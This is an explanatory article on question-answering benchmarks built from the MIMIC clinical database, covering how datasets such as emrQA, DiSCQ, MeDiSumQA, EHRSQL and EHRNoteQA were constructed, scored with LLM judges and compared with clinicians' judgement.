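To reproduce the original EHRNoteQA scores, a second team needs the code, the questions, a compliant way to use GPT-4 as the judge, and continued access to the same version of GPT-4. Open-weight models are easier to keep available because a team can store the exact files. Li and colleagues also saved their judge's decisions, which should make the scores easier to check without running the judge again.

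It is hard to tell how many people use these gated tests. A counter on PhysioNet's *EHRNoteQA* page had recorded 361 registered viewers across both versions by February 2026, with between 7 and 26 people visiting in each of the previous 12 months. That is a tiny share of PhysioNet's registered users. But the counter only started in June 2024 and excludes anyone who looked without logging in. The total is the sum of the viewers for each version (71 and 290), so it may double-count people who opened both. Most importantly, a view doesn't show that someone downloaded the questions or tested a model, and many more people may know the benchmark only through its paper.

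### Does restricted access protect the test?

The same barriers may make the scores more trustworthy. Developers train language models on text collected from the web, but the programs that collect it can't get credentialed access, so a question set behind that barrier should spread more slowly than one on an open website. The ban on training also helps, because a provider that trained on the prompts from one evaluation could expose its next model to the questions, and perhaps to the reference answers that the researcher had sent to the judge.

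This protection is only partial, since Li and colleagues could not rule out that the two proprietary models they probed had already seen MIMIC text. It also depends on every approved user keeping the files private. UK Biobank, a health database with half a million participants, shows how that can fail. Cynddl, a privacy researcher posting on the forum Hacker News, counted 110 takedown notices that UK Biobank had sent to the code-sharing site GitHub, targeting 197 repositories belonging to 170 developers.

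Nobody appears to have published a similar count for MIMIC, but its users face a comparable risk because the licence requires them to publish their code, and a careless upload could include a file of notes or questions. Women in AI's *Open data is transforming medical AI* describes research on public medical imaging datasets that people copied and reposted on Kaggle and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing data and models. If people copied a leaked MIMIC question set in the same way, removing the first upload might not keep it out of future training data.

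## What kinds of question sets are built from MIMIC?

Question sets built from MIMIC differ most in where their questions come from. Some developers fill in question templates by computer, while others ask clinicians what they would want to know or have a language model write the questions. The source largely determines what the answer key looks like and how meaningful a score is. A search for "qa" on PhysioNet returns 11 datasets, a few of them about X-ray images, and other sets are on GitHub.

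### Questions from templates

A template is a question with a gap, such as "What is the dosage of ___?" A program fills the gap with a drug from a patient's note to make a question about that patient. The best-known set built this way is emrQA, from 2018. Its notes come from the i2b2 collections rather than MIMIC, but several MIMIC sets reuse its templates or were built with software trained on its questions.

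Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018) built *emrQA* from questions that medical staff and students had written. Physicians at the US Veterans Administration supplied 976, and an observational study added 15. Eleven medical students wrote the largest group, 5,696 questions about 71 patient records, according to *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018). Software replaced the names of drugs, tests and diseases with placeholders, and experts corrected the results. The resulting 680 templates express only 94 distinct requests, because many are rewordings of each other.

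The answers came from labels that already existed. In the i2b2 notes, experts had marked the drugs and linked them to details such as the dose. Suppose an invented note contains this line:

> Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation.

The labels mark apixaban as the drug, 5 mg as the dose and atrial fibrillation as the reason. A program puts the drug's name into the template to produce "What is the dosage of apixaban?" and stores the whole line as the answer. The same labels produce "Why is the patient taking apixaban?", with the same line as the answer. Pampari and colleagues kept whole lines because clinicians need the context around a fact. They produced 455,837 question-answer pairs on 2,425 notes this way, without having experts write the answers.

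### What an audit of emrQA found

Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, checked the two main parts of emrQA, one on medication and the other on relations between medical problems, tests and treatments. They drew 50 question-answer pairs from each part, had medical experts write their own answers and compared these with emrQA's.

They used two common measures. Exact match gives credit only if two answers are identical, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let *p* be the share of words in the given answer that also appear in the reference, and *r* the share of words in the reference that appear in the given answer. Then F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). If the reference is "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" and a model answers "apixaban 5 mg", *p* is 1 and *r* is 3/5, so F1 is 0.75 and the exact-match score is zero.

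emrQA's answers exactly matched the experts' 92% of the time on relations but only 26% of the time on medication, where the average F1 was 74.7%. Many medication notes split sentences across lines, so an answer that consists of one line is often only part of a sentence. In one case, the correct answer was that one antibiotic had replaced another, but emrQA's answer left out the first antibiotic and included an unrelated remark that the patient had no fever.

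Such errors limit how high a good system can score. A medical expert would get an F1 of about 75% on the medication questions, and DocReader, a reading program from 2017, already got 70%. Beyond that point, a program could raise its score mainly by learning to reproduce broken lines.

The questions were also shallow. In the samples, 96% of the medication answers and all of the relation answers contained the key phrase of the question, because the label that fills the gap in a question comes from the line that serves as its answer. A program can find the apixaban line by searching for "apixaban", using no information about what the drug does. The team examined 100 of DocReader's mistakes and judged that only 2% might have come from a lack of medical knowledge. They attributed 90% to flaws in the dataset or to answers that contained the key information but began or ended in a different place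 from the reference answer.

For the audit, medical experts also wrote 50 new questions about MIMIC-III notes. DocReader, trained on emrQA's relation questions, had an F1 of 53% on the new ones, compared with 95% on emrQA itself. It scored 72% on the 12 questions that followed emrQA's templates, 57% on 21 rewordings and 35% on 17 questions of new kinds. These groups are tiny, but the score fell by more than 20 points even on familiar templates, so unfamiliar notes probably caused part of the drop and unfamiliar wording the rest.

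### Machine-written questions on MIMIC-III

To study this drop properly, researchers needed a larger MIMIC test set. Yue, Zhang and colleagues built one for *CliniQG4QA* (2020) from 36 MIMIC-III discharge summaries, avoiding the few notes that also appear in emrQA.

Three models trained on emrQA generate the questions. The first picks out a passage worth asking about, such as the invented "Metoprolol held overnight for low blood pressure". The second predicts how a question about it might begin, perhaps with "Why was", and the third completes it as "Why was metoprolol held?" The passage is the answer. Predicting the opening words first produced more varied questions, including "why" and "when" questions that simpler models rarely or never produced.

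Three clinical experts then made the test set. They could write any question that a passage in the note answered. To save effort, they could also keep any of the models' suggested questions that sounded natural. They kept 975 of these and wrote 312 themselves, and another expert checked all 1,287.

The questions that the experts approved were still similar to emrQA's. In *Learning to Ask Like a Physician*, Lehman, Lialin and colleagues (2022) randomly sampled 100 of the 975 machine-written questions and found that 96% were emrQA templates with the gaps filled in. In a sample of the questions that the experts had written from scratch, 54% were also filled-in emrQA templates.

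Some overlap with emrQA's templates is natural, since they began as clinicians' questions and there are few ways to ask about a dose. Lehman and colleagues' collection gives an idea of how much to expect, because its clinicians could ask whatever they liked. Only 22% of a sample of their questions fitted an emrQA template, and most of those were as simple as the name of a disease or test followed by a question mark. Yue and colleagues' experts had seen the machine's suggestions and had to ask questions that the note answered, both of which probably made their questions more like the templates.

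The set is therefore a fair test of whether a system trained on emrQA can handle notes from another hospital, but a weak test of whether it can handle questions that clinicians would really ask. Yue and colleagues acknowledged a possible bias, because the models that generated a system's training questions also contributed to its test set. They argued that human-made datasets have the same problem when the same people write both the training and test questions.

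### Questions that clinicians ask

Lehman and colleagues wanted questions that were not written to fit a known answer. They asked ten medical experts, from senior medical students to practising doctors, to imagine taking over a patient from another physician. Each expert read MIMIC-III discharge summaries line by line, wrote down anything they would want to know for the patient's future care, and marked the words that prompted each question. They could ask questions even if the record might not contain the answer.

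The resulting dataset, DiSCQ (Discharge Summary Clinical Questions), has 2,029 questions on 114 summaries. Kweon and colleagues used it to check their own benchmark, EHRNoteQA, but counted 1,089 questions, probably because they treated all questions prompted by one passage as a single item.

In an invented example of this kind, the words "started apixaban" prompt the question "Any prior bleeds?", which a doctor would ask because apixaban thins the blood. The dataset's questions average 4.4 words, compared with 7.8 in emrQA, and about half make no sense without the passage that prompted them.

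DiSCQ has no reference answers, which makes it hard to use as a test. If an earlier note mentions a bleeding ulcer, the answer to the invented question is yes. If no note mentions a bleed, the best answer is "not recorded" rather than "no". A grader would have to search the patient's whole record to tell which case applies. One of the paper's physicians looked at 100 questions and would have searched for answers in the notes alone for 56, the tables alone for 20, both for 21 and outside sources for 3.

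Lehman and colleagues tried to answer the clinicians' questions automatically with a program trained on emrQA. It searched the rest of the summary and then the patient's earlier notes, and it always returned something. Medical experts judged that it fully answered 7.5% of the questions and partly answered another 15%. The team then checked 50 of the failures and found that the record contained an answer in 36% of them and apparently did not in the rest. An ordinary accuracy score would not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

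The experts often disagreed as well. Two experts reading the same summary picked largely different passages to ask about, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Ten other doctors might therefore have written a very different test. Agreement on whether an answer was good enough was moderate, at 0.47. Scoring a model on DiSCQ requires either writing an answer key or paying clinicians to mark each answer, and neither will remove all of this disagreement.

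Lehman and colleagues also trained models to ask questions, which raised a similar problem. They used three automatic measures of similarity to compare the models' questions with the clinicians', and none correlated with the experts' ratings. A doctor might reasonably ask several things about one passage, so a good question can be very different from the one the clinician wrote.

### Questions for patients

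Some MIMIC-IV discharge summaries end with a letter that explains the stay to the patient in plain language. *MeDiSumQA* (Dada, Koraş and colleagues, 2025) uses these letters as a source of answers that hospital staff have already written.

They found the letters by searching for the usual opening sentence, then had Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, split each letter into sentences. A program checked that every sentence still matched the original. Llama 3 then wrote questions from the patient's point of view and identified the sentence that answered each one. Finally, the team removed the letter from the summary so that the model being tested would have to find the answer in the technical part.

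For example, an invented letter might contain the sentence "You had a blood clot in your leg, so we started a blood thinner." The model uses this to write the question "Why did I need a blood thinner?" and the answer "You had a blood clot in your leg". The model being tested sees only the doctors' version, "LE duplex positive for DVT, started apixaban". It has to work out that DVT (deep vein thrombosis) is a clot in a deep vein and say so in words a patient would understand.

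Llama 3 produced 500 question-answer pairs, and a physician kept 416. The physician rejected a pair if the answer was incomplete or didn't fit the question, if the question gave the answer away, or if the answer appeared only in the letter. The physician also rejected unsafe answers, such as an instruction to take the blood thinner Coumadin that didn't mention the blood tests it requires. Dada and colleagues state on the dataset's PhysioNet page that a single physician did this review, so there is no measure of how often a second physician would have agreed.

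Only 4.8% of the questions concern care after discharge, which is what patients most need to know about once they are home. Dada and colleagues suggest that discharge summaries contain less information about it. The rule against answers found only in the letter may also have removed some of these questions, because patient instructions tend to be in the letter.

Dada and colleagues scored the answers with five automatic measures of similarity to the reference, covering shared words, meaning and medical terms. The average of the five is hard to interpret without their two comparisons. Repeating the question instead of answering it scored 20.9 out of 100, and rewording the correct answer scored only 44.7. The best of the seven models they tested, a small version of Llama 3.1, scored 31.4. One model trained on medical text scored 19.5, less than the score for repeating the question.

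A physician also rated 100 of the answers, 50 from each of two models. Answers with higher automatic scores generally got better ratings, but low scores were less reliable. The fifth of Llama 3.1's answers with the lowest automatic scores still averaged above 4 out of 5 for factual accuracy. In a separate blind comparison, the physician preferred some of that model's answers to the reference answers. The automatic scores can help rank models that differ clearly, but a low score on a single question may mean only that the answer was worded differently from the reference.

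Other developers have used models to write questions about discharge summaries. EHR-DS-QA is a synthetic set of this kind, and EHRNote-ChatQA used a model to draft linked series of questions from templates. ArchEHR-QA uses patients' questions.

### Questions about tables

Databases offer a way around some of these marking problems, because a computer can look up the answer. Researchers usually have the model translate a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, in a task known as text-to-SQL. Suppose a doctor asks, "How many patients with pneumonia stayed in hospital for more than a week?", and the database contains this invented table:

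| patient_id | diagnosis | days_in_hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | pneumonia | 9 |
| 102 | pneumonia | 4 |
| 103 | hip fracture | 12 |
| 104 | pneumonia | 15 |
| 104 | pneumonia | 8 |

The model should write a query like this:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)
FROM admissions
WHERE diagnosis = 'pneumonia'
AND days_in_hospital > 7;
```

The database selects the three pneumonia rows with more than seven days, which have 9, 15 and 8 days. Two of these rows belong to patient 104, but DISTINCT counts each patient once, so the result is 2. If a model omitted DISTINCT, its query would return 3.

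Execution scoring runs the model's query and the reference query on the same database and compares the results. The model can write its query in any way that works, but a wrong query can pass by luck. If the model's query had selected stays of at least seven days instead of more than seven, the result would still be 2, because nobody in the table stayed exactly seven. A stricter measure requires the two queries to match word for word. This removes the lucky passes but can reject a correct query that lists its conditions in a different order.

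Wang, Shi and Reddy (2019) introduced MIMICSQL, the first large text-to-SQL dataset for MIMIC, in *Text-to-SQL Generation for Question Answering on Electronic Medical Records*. They condensed MIMIC-III into five tables and used a program to generate paired questions and queries from templates. Eight freelancers with medical knowledge then discarded unrealistic questions, such as one about married newborns, and reworded the rest, which left 10,000 pairs.

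Wang and colleagues' best system got the right result for 94% of the test questions in their template form, but only 65% after people reworded them. The rewording didn't change the medical content, so much of the higher score depended on familiar phrasing.

#### When the tables and the notes disagree

Bardhan, Colas and colleagues (2022) combined tables with notes in *DrugEHRQA*. They took 505 MIMIC-III discharge summaries in which experts had already labelled the drugs, and filled nine templates, five of them from emrQA, to produce 70,381 questions. For each question, they queried the tables for one answer and looked for another in the labels on the notes.

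The two sources often differ. Both contained an answer to 18.1% of the questions, and for 7.1% of all questions the two answers had nothing in common. Some of these differences are harmless, since a table may give a dose in milligrams where the note gives a number of tablets.

Bardhan and colleagues used fixed rules to choose a preferred answer. If only one source had an answer, they used it, and if the sources shared an answer, they chose that. Otherwise they usually trusted the tables, reasoning that staff keep them up to date. They made an exception for questions about which drug treats which problem, because MIMIC-III's tables list drugs and diagnoses without connecting them. The rules are sensible, but they produce a single preferred answer where two may be correct, so a model that answers "two tablets" could be marked wrong if the preferred answer is "10 mg".

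#### Questions that the database can't answer

*EHRSQL* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) includes questions that the database can't answer, because hospital staff don't know exactly what it contains and will sometimes ask such questions. The researchers polled 222 staff members at a South Korean university hospital, including nurses, physicians and insurance reviewers, about what they would ask a voice assistant that could search patient records. The replies became 174 templates for answerable questions and 56 for unanswerable ones. Four graduate students spent five months writing the queries for MIMIC-III and eICU. The set has 24,411 questions.

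Staff often used time phrases such as "this year" or "the last visit" in their questions, and 93% of EHRSQL's queries involve a time, compared with 27% in MIMICSQL. MIMIC-III's shifted dates cover more than a century, so Lee and colleagues moved all admissions to between 2100 and 2105 and treated the end of 2105 as the present. They also added a table of invented costs for questions about money. They protected patients by shuffling values between them before filling in the templates. A correct answer in EHRSQL therefore matches the modified database but may not be true of any real patient.

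A third of the test questions are unanswerable. Some need outside knowledge, such as a drug's side effects, and others need information that isn't in the database, such as a patient's next appointment. Lee and colleagues report the share of attempted questions that a model answers correctly (precision) and the share of answerable questions that it answers correctly (recall). When T5, a small language model, attempted every question on MIMIC-III, its recall was 95% but its precision was only 64%. When it declined the questions it was least certain about, precision rose to 89% and recall fell to 91%. However, the team set the cut-off for declining knowing that a third of the questions were unanswerable, and a hospital would not know this proportion in advance.

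*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that the same group built from EHRSQL. They used the open MIMIC-IV demo, which has 100 patients, so that teams could use commercial models without breaking the rules on sharing data. They also added harder unanswerable questions, because other researchers had shown that simple filters could catch most of the original ones.

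The scoring rule penalised wrong answers heavily. A system earned 1 point for a correct answer or for declining an unanswerable question, and 0 for declining an answerable one. It lost *c* points for a wrong answer or for attempting an unanswerable question, with *c* set to 10 in the main ranking. The organisers then averaged the points and expressed them as a percentage.

Suppose a system is given 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions. It answers 70 correctly and 5 wrongly, and declines the other 25, including all 20 unanswerable ones. It earns 70 + 20 − 50 = 40 points, or 40%, although it handled 90 of the 100 questions correctly. If a question is known to be answerable and the system has a probability *p* of getting it right, answering gains *p* − 10(1 − *p*) points on average. Declining gains zero, so answering is better only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%.

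A system that declined every question would have scored 20%, and one of the eight teams scored −713%. The winners, from LG AI Research and the Korean university KAIST, scored 81%. Their published scores imply that they made 8 penalised mistakes in 1,167 questions. The organisers caution that one effective technique, training a model on its own guesses about the test questions, might not work in a live system. Because the database held only 100 patients, wrong queries may also have returned the right answer by chance more often than they would have in the full MIMIC-IV.

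#### From single queries to agents

In more recent tests, the model acts as an agent, which can take several steps and use tools before it answers. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) introduces EHR-ChatQA, in which a second language model plays a user who asks vague questions about a health-record database. The user might say "sugar" where the database uses "glucose", or change the request halfway through. The agent has to clarify what the user wants, look up the right terms and write the query. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tests agents on questions about records in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. In September 2026 PhysioNet released data from 500 MIMIC-III admissions, with each patient's records gathered into one structured file for language models to query.

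### The question sets compared

EHRSQL 2024 in the table below is the competition version of EHRSQL. A few hundred templates can produce hundreds of thousands of similar questions, so the item counts don't indicate quality.

| Dataset | Source | Items | Who wrote the questions | Who wrote the answers | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| emrQA | i2b2 notes | 455,837 | A program, from clinicians' and students' questions | Nobody; a program selected lines using experts' labels | Exact match and F1 |
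| Yue and colleagues' MIMIC-III set | 36 MIMIC-III discharge summaries | 1,287 | Models (975, approved by experts) and experts (312) | Nobody; the answers are passages from the notes | Exact match and F1 |
| DiSCQ | 114 MIMIC-III discharge summaries | 2,029 | Ten medical experts | Nobody; there is no key | Clinicians' judgement |
| MeDiSumQA | MIMIC-IV discharge summaries | 416 | Llama 3, with a physician's review | Hospital staff, sometimes reworded by Llama 3 | Similarity to the reference |
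| MIMICSQL | Five tables from MIMIC-III | 10,000 | A program, with rewording by freelancers | The database, using a program's queries | Matching results or matching queries |
| DrugEHRQA | MIMIC-III tables and 505 discharge summaries | 70,381 | A program, from nine templates | The database and experts' labels | Comparison with the stored query or answer |
| EHRSQL | MIMIC-III and eICU tables | 24,411 | Hospital staff, with rewording by people and models | The database, using graduate students' queries | Matching results, with precision and recall |
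| EHRSQL 2024 | MIMIC-IV demo tables | 7,454 | Hospital staff, with rewording by ChatGPT and added unanswerable questions | The database, using reference queries | Matching results, with penalties for wrong answers |

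## Do EHRNoteQA scores track clinicians' judgement?

EHRNoteQA scores track clinicians' judgement only roughly. In a 2024 study, models that scored higher on EHRNoteQA usually got better marks from clinicians on other questions about discharge summaries. But the study compared only 19 models, all now old, and scores on an ordinary medical exam matched the clinicians' ranking almost as well. Strong models now score between about 90% and 95% on EHRNoteQA, which is too close together for their order to mean much.

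### How GPT-4 and three clinicians wrote the questions

Kweon and colleagues presented EHRNoteQA at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They had in mind a doctor catching up on a patient's earlier hospital stays, who may have to read several discharge summaries.

EHRNoteQA includes only patients whose notes were short enough for the models of the time. Most open-weight models could read about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once and a few could read 8,000, while a MIMIC-IV patient's discharge summaries total about 8,000 on average. The team shortened the notes by a tenth by removing surplus white space, then sorted patients into two levels. Level 1 patients have up to 3,000 tokens of notes and Level 2 patients have 3,000 to 7,000, which leaves room for instructions and an answer. The two levels cover about 70% of patients. The rest have the longest records, so the benchmark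 excludes many of the people whose charts are hardest to read.

The team then drew 1,000 patients at random, 550 from Level 1 and 450 from Level 2, with equal numbers for each count of discharge summaries. As a result, 57% of the final questions concern patients with two or three summaries, though only 16% of patients in the two levels have that many. The test therefore has more questions that require comparing stays, but its average score doesn't estimate how a model would do on a typical patient.

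GPT-4 drafted each item in two steps. It was first instructed to write one question that a doctor might really ask and that could be answered clearly from the notes, but not without them. It then wrote the correct answer and four wrong options that mentioned things from the same notes. It was also instructed not to make the correct option the longest, since a test-taker could learn to pick long answers. The drafts cost about $3,000.

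Three clinicians divided the 1,000 draft questions among themselves and reviewed them over two months. They removed 38 that were clinically unimportant or that no doctor would ask. In the remaining 962, they revised 206 questions (21%), 338 answers (35%) and 966 wrong options (25%). They changed some answers only because they had changed the question.

One published item shows how a clinician's revision can improve a question. The item asks how doctors treated a patient's adnexal mass, a growth beside the uterus. The correct answer is that surgeons removed the uterus and both ovaries and fallopian tubes. One of GPT-4's wrong options was a list of drugs the patient took home, an implausible treatment for a growth. The clinician replaced it with removal of the uterus and only the right ovary and tube, so a model now has to find out from the notes whether the surgeons operated on one side or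 both.

Other revisions corrected clear mistakes. GPT-4 gave one man's diagnosis after a second admission as a seizure disorder and drug abuse, and the clinician changed it to constipation. Because only one clinician reviewed each item, nobody knows how many similar mistakes remain. The dataset file records who reviewed each item, so users can check whether models do unusually badly on the items one clinician reviewed. The only update that Kweon and colleagues list on the dataset's page corrects punctuation, grammar and a misspelling.

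Treatment is the most common topic in EHRNoteQA, covered by 64% of questions. The cause of a problem is covered by 20% and test results by 14%, but future plans by only 5% and instructions to the patient by 3%. The shares for all ten topics add up to 171% because many questions cover more than one. For example, one question covers both the cause of a patient's shortness of breath and how the hospital managed it. Scoring is all or nothing, so a model that gets only half of such a question right receives no credit.

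### How a second GPT-4 model marks the answers

EHRNoteQA has a multiple-choice and an open-ended format, and an LLM judge scores the answers in both. The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but its appendix specifies GPT-4-Turbo, a later version than the one used to write the questions.

In the multiple-choice format, the model being tested writes a reply, and the judge decides whether it matches the correct option. This avoids penalising a model that names the right treatment but omits the option's letter. The researchers checked 270 of these decisions by hand and found 98% correct.

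In the open-ended format, the judge checks the model's answer against the notes and the reference answer and scores it 1 or 0. An answer also gets 0 if it wrongly states that the notes don't contain the information. The judge sometimes gave different verdicts on the same answer, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. Kweon and colleagues therefore ran it five times on each answer and used the most common verdict, which cost about $40 per model.

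Three clinicians also marked 270 open-ended answers, ten from each of the 27 models tested. The judge's agreement with each clinician (Cohen's kappa) was 0.757, 0.855 and 0.880. The clinicians' agreement with each other ranged from 0.808 to 0.903, so the judge agreed with two of them about as well as the clinicians agreed among themselves.

Kappa is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the share of answers on which two markers agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both markers pass 75% of the answers, which is close to the models' average score, chance agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. A kappa of 0.855 then means that they agree on about 95% of answers and differ on about 15 of the 270. With a kappa of 0.757, they would differ on about 25 answers.

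That is accurate enough to separate a good model from a poor one, but less adequate for assessing the best models, which failed only about 10% of the open-ended questions. Disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out, but ten answers per model are too few to show whether the judge's scores are too high for any particular model.

The clinicians also saw the reference answer while marking. Their agreement with the judge therefore shows that the judge applies the answer key much as a clinician would, but not that the key is right.

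### The 2024 results

The table gives selected results, in per cent. A dash means that the model couldn't read notes as long as those in Level 2.

| Model | Multiple choice, Level 1 | Multiple choice, Level 2 | Open-ended, Level 1 | Open-ended, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.16 | 95.15 | 91.30 | 89.61 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 95.27 | 94.23 | 91.30 | 86.61 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.33 | 91.92 | 89.04 | 86.84 |
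| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 88.28 | 84.99 | 82.23 | 75.52 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.52 | 86.61 | 88.28 | 81.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.04 | 64.90 | 72.97 | 53.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.78 | – | 58.98 | – |

Every model that could process longer records scored lower on them, but the size of the drop varied widely. On the multiple-choice questions, Mixtral lost 1 point between Level 1 (shorter records) and Level 2 (longer records), while Mistral 7B lost 17. A model's score on short records was therefore a poor predictor of its score on long ones.

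Within Level 2, GPT-4 also scored lower when patients had more summaries, answering 97% of the multiple-choice questions correctly for patients with two and 92% for those with three.

GPT-4 wrote the questions, another GPT-4 model marked the answers, and both were among the models tested, so the marking could have favoured GPT-4 models. The open-ended results show no large bias of this kind, because Meta's Llama 3 came within about 2 points of both GPT-4 models on Level 1 and narrowly beat one of them on Level 2. It isn't clear which one it beat, because a more detailed table in the paper's appendix implies that the Level 2 open-ended scores reported for GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo are swapped.

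### The comparison with clinicians

Kweon and colleagues tested whether a high EHRNoteQA score predicts that clinicians will like a model's answers to questions that GPT-4 didn't write. They used DiSCQ, a set of questions that medical experts wrote while reading MIMIC-III discharge summaries.

EHRNoteQA randomly chose 300 questions and gave each of three clinicians a different 100. It rewrote each question to include the words in the note that had prompted it. For example, "Were interventions done?" became "With respect to atrial fibrillation, were interventions done?" Nineteen models answered every question. Each clinician then marked 1,900 answers as correct or incorrect against the notes, with the models in a shuffled order.

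This gave every model three marks out of 100, one from each clinician. The researchers compared these marks with the models' EHRNoteQA scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The average over both formats and all three clinicians was 0.78. Kendall's tau averaged 0.62, which means that EHRNoteQA and the clinicians agreed on which model was better in roughly 81% of pairs.

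Calculated from the published scores, Spearman's correlation between the models' open-ended scores and their total marks is 0.81. Each total is the sum of a model's three marks, out of 300. Ignoring a small correction for ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Here Σ*d*² is 214, so the correlation is 1 − 1,284/6,840.

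The chat version of Llama 2 70B accounts for about half of that Σ*d*². It tied for fourth place on open-ended EHRNoteQA, with 79%, but ranked fifteenth with the clinicians, who accepted only 46% of its answers. A hospital choosing among these models by EHRNoteQA score could have picked one that its doctors would rate below several models a tenth of its size.

#### How EHRNoteQA compares with other tests

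Kweon and colleagues repeated the comparison with twelve other benchmarks. The table averages the correlations over the three clinicians for a selection of them.

| Ranking compared with a clinician's marks | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Another clinician's marks | 0.89 |
| EHRNoteQA, open-ended | 0.79 |
| EHRNoteQA, multiple choice | 0.77 |
| MMLU, six medical and biological subjects | 0.71 |
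| TruthfulQA | 0.68 |
| emrQA | 0.67 |
| MedQA | 0.59 |
| Yue and colleagues' MIMIC-III set | 0.52 |
| PubMedQA | 0.12 |

The clinicians ranked the models very similarly even though each had marked different questions. This is good evidence that their marks reflected real differences between the models. Their level of agreement also sets a practical limit of about 0.89 on how closely any benchmark could track their judgement.

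EHRNoteQA came closest to that limit, but only by a small margin. MMLU is a general exam, and the subjects used here, such as anatomy and genetics, don't involve patient records. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions and isn't a medical test, yet it tracked clinicians' judgement about as well as emrQA, whose questions come from real clinical notes. This is probably because the better models in this group were better at almost everything, so many different tests ranked them similarly.

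The paper slightly overstates EHRNoteQA's lead when it says the benchmark had the highest correlation in both formats for all three clinicians. For one clinician, the correlation was 0.804 for medical MMLU and 0.801 for open-ended EHRNoteQA.

#### How uncertain the 0.78 is

Nineteen models are a small sample, and the correlation of *r* = 0.78 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.9. The standard method used here converts *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models. This gives a *z* of 1.05 and a standard error of 0.25. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *z*, converted back to the scale of *r*.

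The same calculation for medical MMLU's 0.71 gives an interval of about 0.4 to 0.9. Because both benchmarks ranked the same models, the overlap between their intervals doesn't settle whether the correlations differ. Williams's test, which is designed for comparing correlations that share a sample, gives a p-value of about 0.3 for the clinicians' combined marks, where the correlations are 0.81 for EHRNoteQA and 0.71 for medical MMLU. If the two benchmarks tracked clinicians equally well, a gap at least this large would still appear about three times in ten.

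Even these intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat the 19 models as independent. The study is closer to a comparison of three model families, as 13 of the models are versions of Llama 2, four come from Mistral 7B and two are MPT models.

#### What the comparison left out

The researchers compared only Level 1 scores with clinicians' judgement, so the comparison doesn't validate Level 2, where the 2024 results were quite different for some models. They excluded all three GPT models because the public leaderboard that supplied the general benchmark scores didn't include them. Three more models, including Llama 3 70B, came out too late. The comparison therefore left out the strongest systems in the 2024 results.

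The DiSCQ questions came from other people, which avoided one source of bias, but the notes came from the same Boston hospital. Kweon and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ elsewhere and suggest using EHRNoteQA as a first step when a hospital chooses a model. That seems reasonable, provided the hospital then tests the leading models on its own notes.

A rank correlation also doesn't reflect how high the scores are. On average, the 19 models scored 79% on the multiple-choice questions and 72% on the open-ended ones, but the clinicians accepted only 52% of their answers to DiSCQ questions, so an EHRNoteQA score of 80% doesn't mean that doctors would accept 80% of a model's answers. Part of the gap may come from questions that the notes don't answer. GPT-4 was told to ask only questions that the notes clearly answered, whereas the experts who wrote the DiSCQ questions asked whatever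 they wanted to know.

#### Why the marking method matters

The same experiment supports the LLM judge more strongly than it supports the questions. The researchers scored the same open-ended EHRNoteQA answers in several other ways and compared each set of scores with the clinicians' marks. BLEU, which counts short runs of words shared with the reference answer, had an average correlation of 0.07 with those marks. ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording, reached 0.42. A program that compares the meanings of sentences reached 0.70, and the LLM judge reached 0.79.

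Multiple-choice scores also depend on how the model's answer is chosen. Many researchers use the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, instead of letting it write a reply. Using this method lowered the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.63. It also raised qCammel-13's score from 71% to 76% and lowered WizardLM-13b's from 81% to 76%.

### Why scores have stopped rising

GPT-4 scored 97.16% and 95.15% on the two levels of multiple-choice questions, or 96.3% overall (926 of 962 correct). Two years later, much more capable models had not beaten that score. *EHRNote-ChatQA* reports 95.43% (918 correct) for OpenAI's gpt-5.4. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports 95.0% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and still lists GPT-4's 2024 scores as the best outside result.

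A difference of eight questions is too small to show that GPT-4 is better. With 962 questions and scores this high, each score has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. But two years of progress should have produced a clear gain if the test could still measure improvement near the top.

#### Differences in how the teams ran the test

Part of the explanation may be that teams ran the test differently. The two 2026 reports have five models in common, and their scores for the same model differ by up to 3 points.

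| Model | EHRNote-ChatQA | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.0 | 93.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.5 | 90.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 91.2 | 90.7 |
| MedGemma 4B | 81.0 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80.9 | 78.0 |

Google notes that changing the prompt sometimes changed benchmark scores significantly. It also ran each question only once and left most models at their default settings, which allow some randomness. Gemini 3 Flash beats Gemma 3 27B by more than 3 points in one report and narrowly loses to it in the other, so the ranking of the models is also unstable.

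A technical fault can distort a score far more. In the *EHRNote-ChatQA* results, Ministral-3-14B scored 64%, while a smaller model from the same family scored 91%. The larger model often returned an empty reply to the first question of a conversation. Every EHRNoteQA question starts a new conversation, so the larger model left 310 of the 962 questions blank. Its score corresponds to 616 correct answers among the other 652, or 94%, close to gpt-5.4's result.

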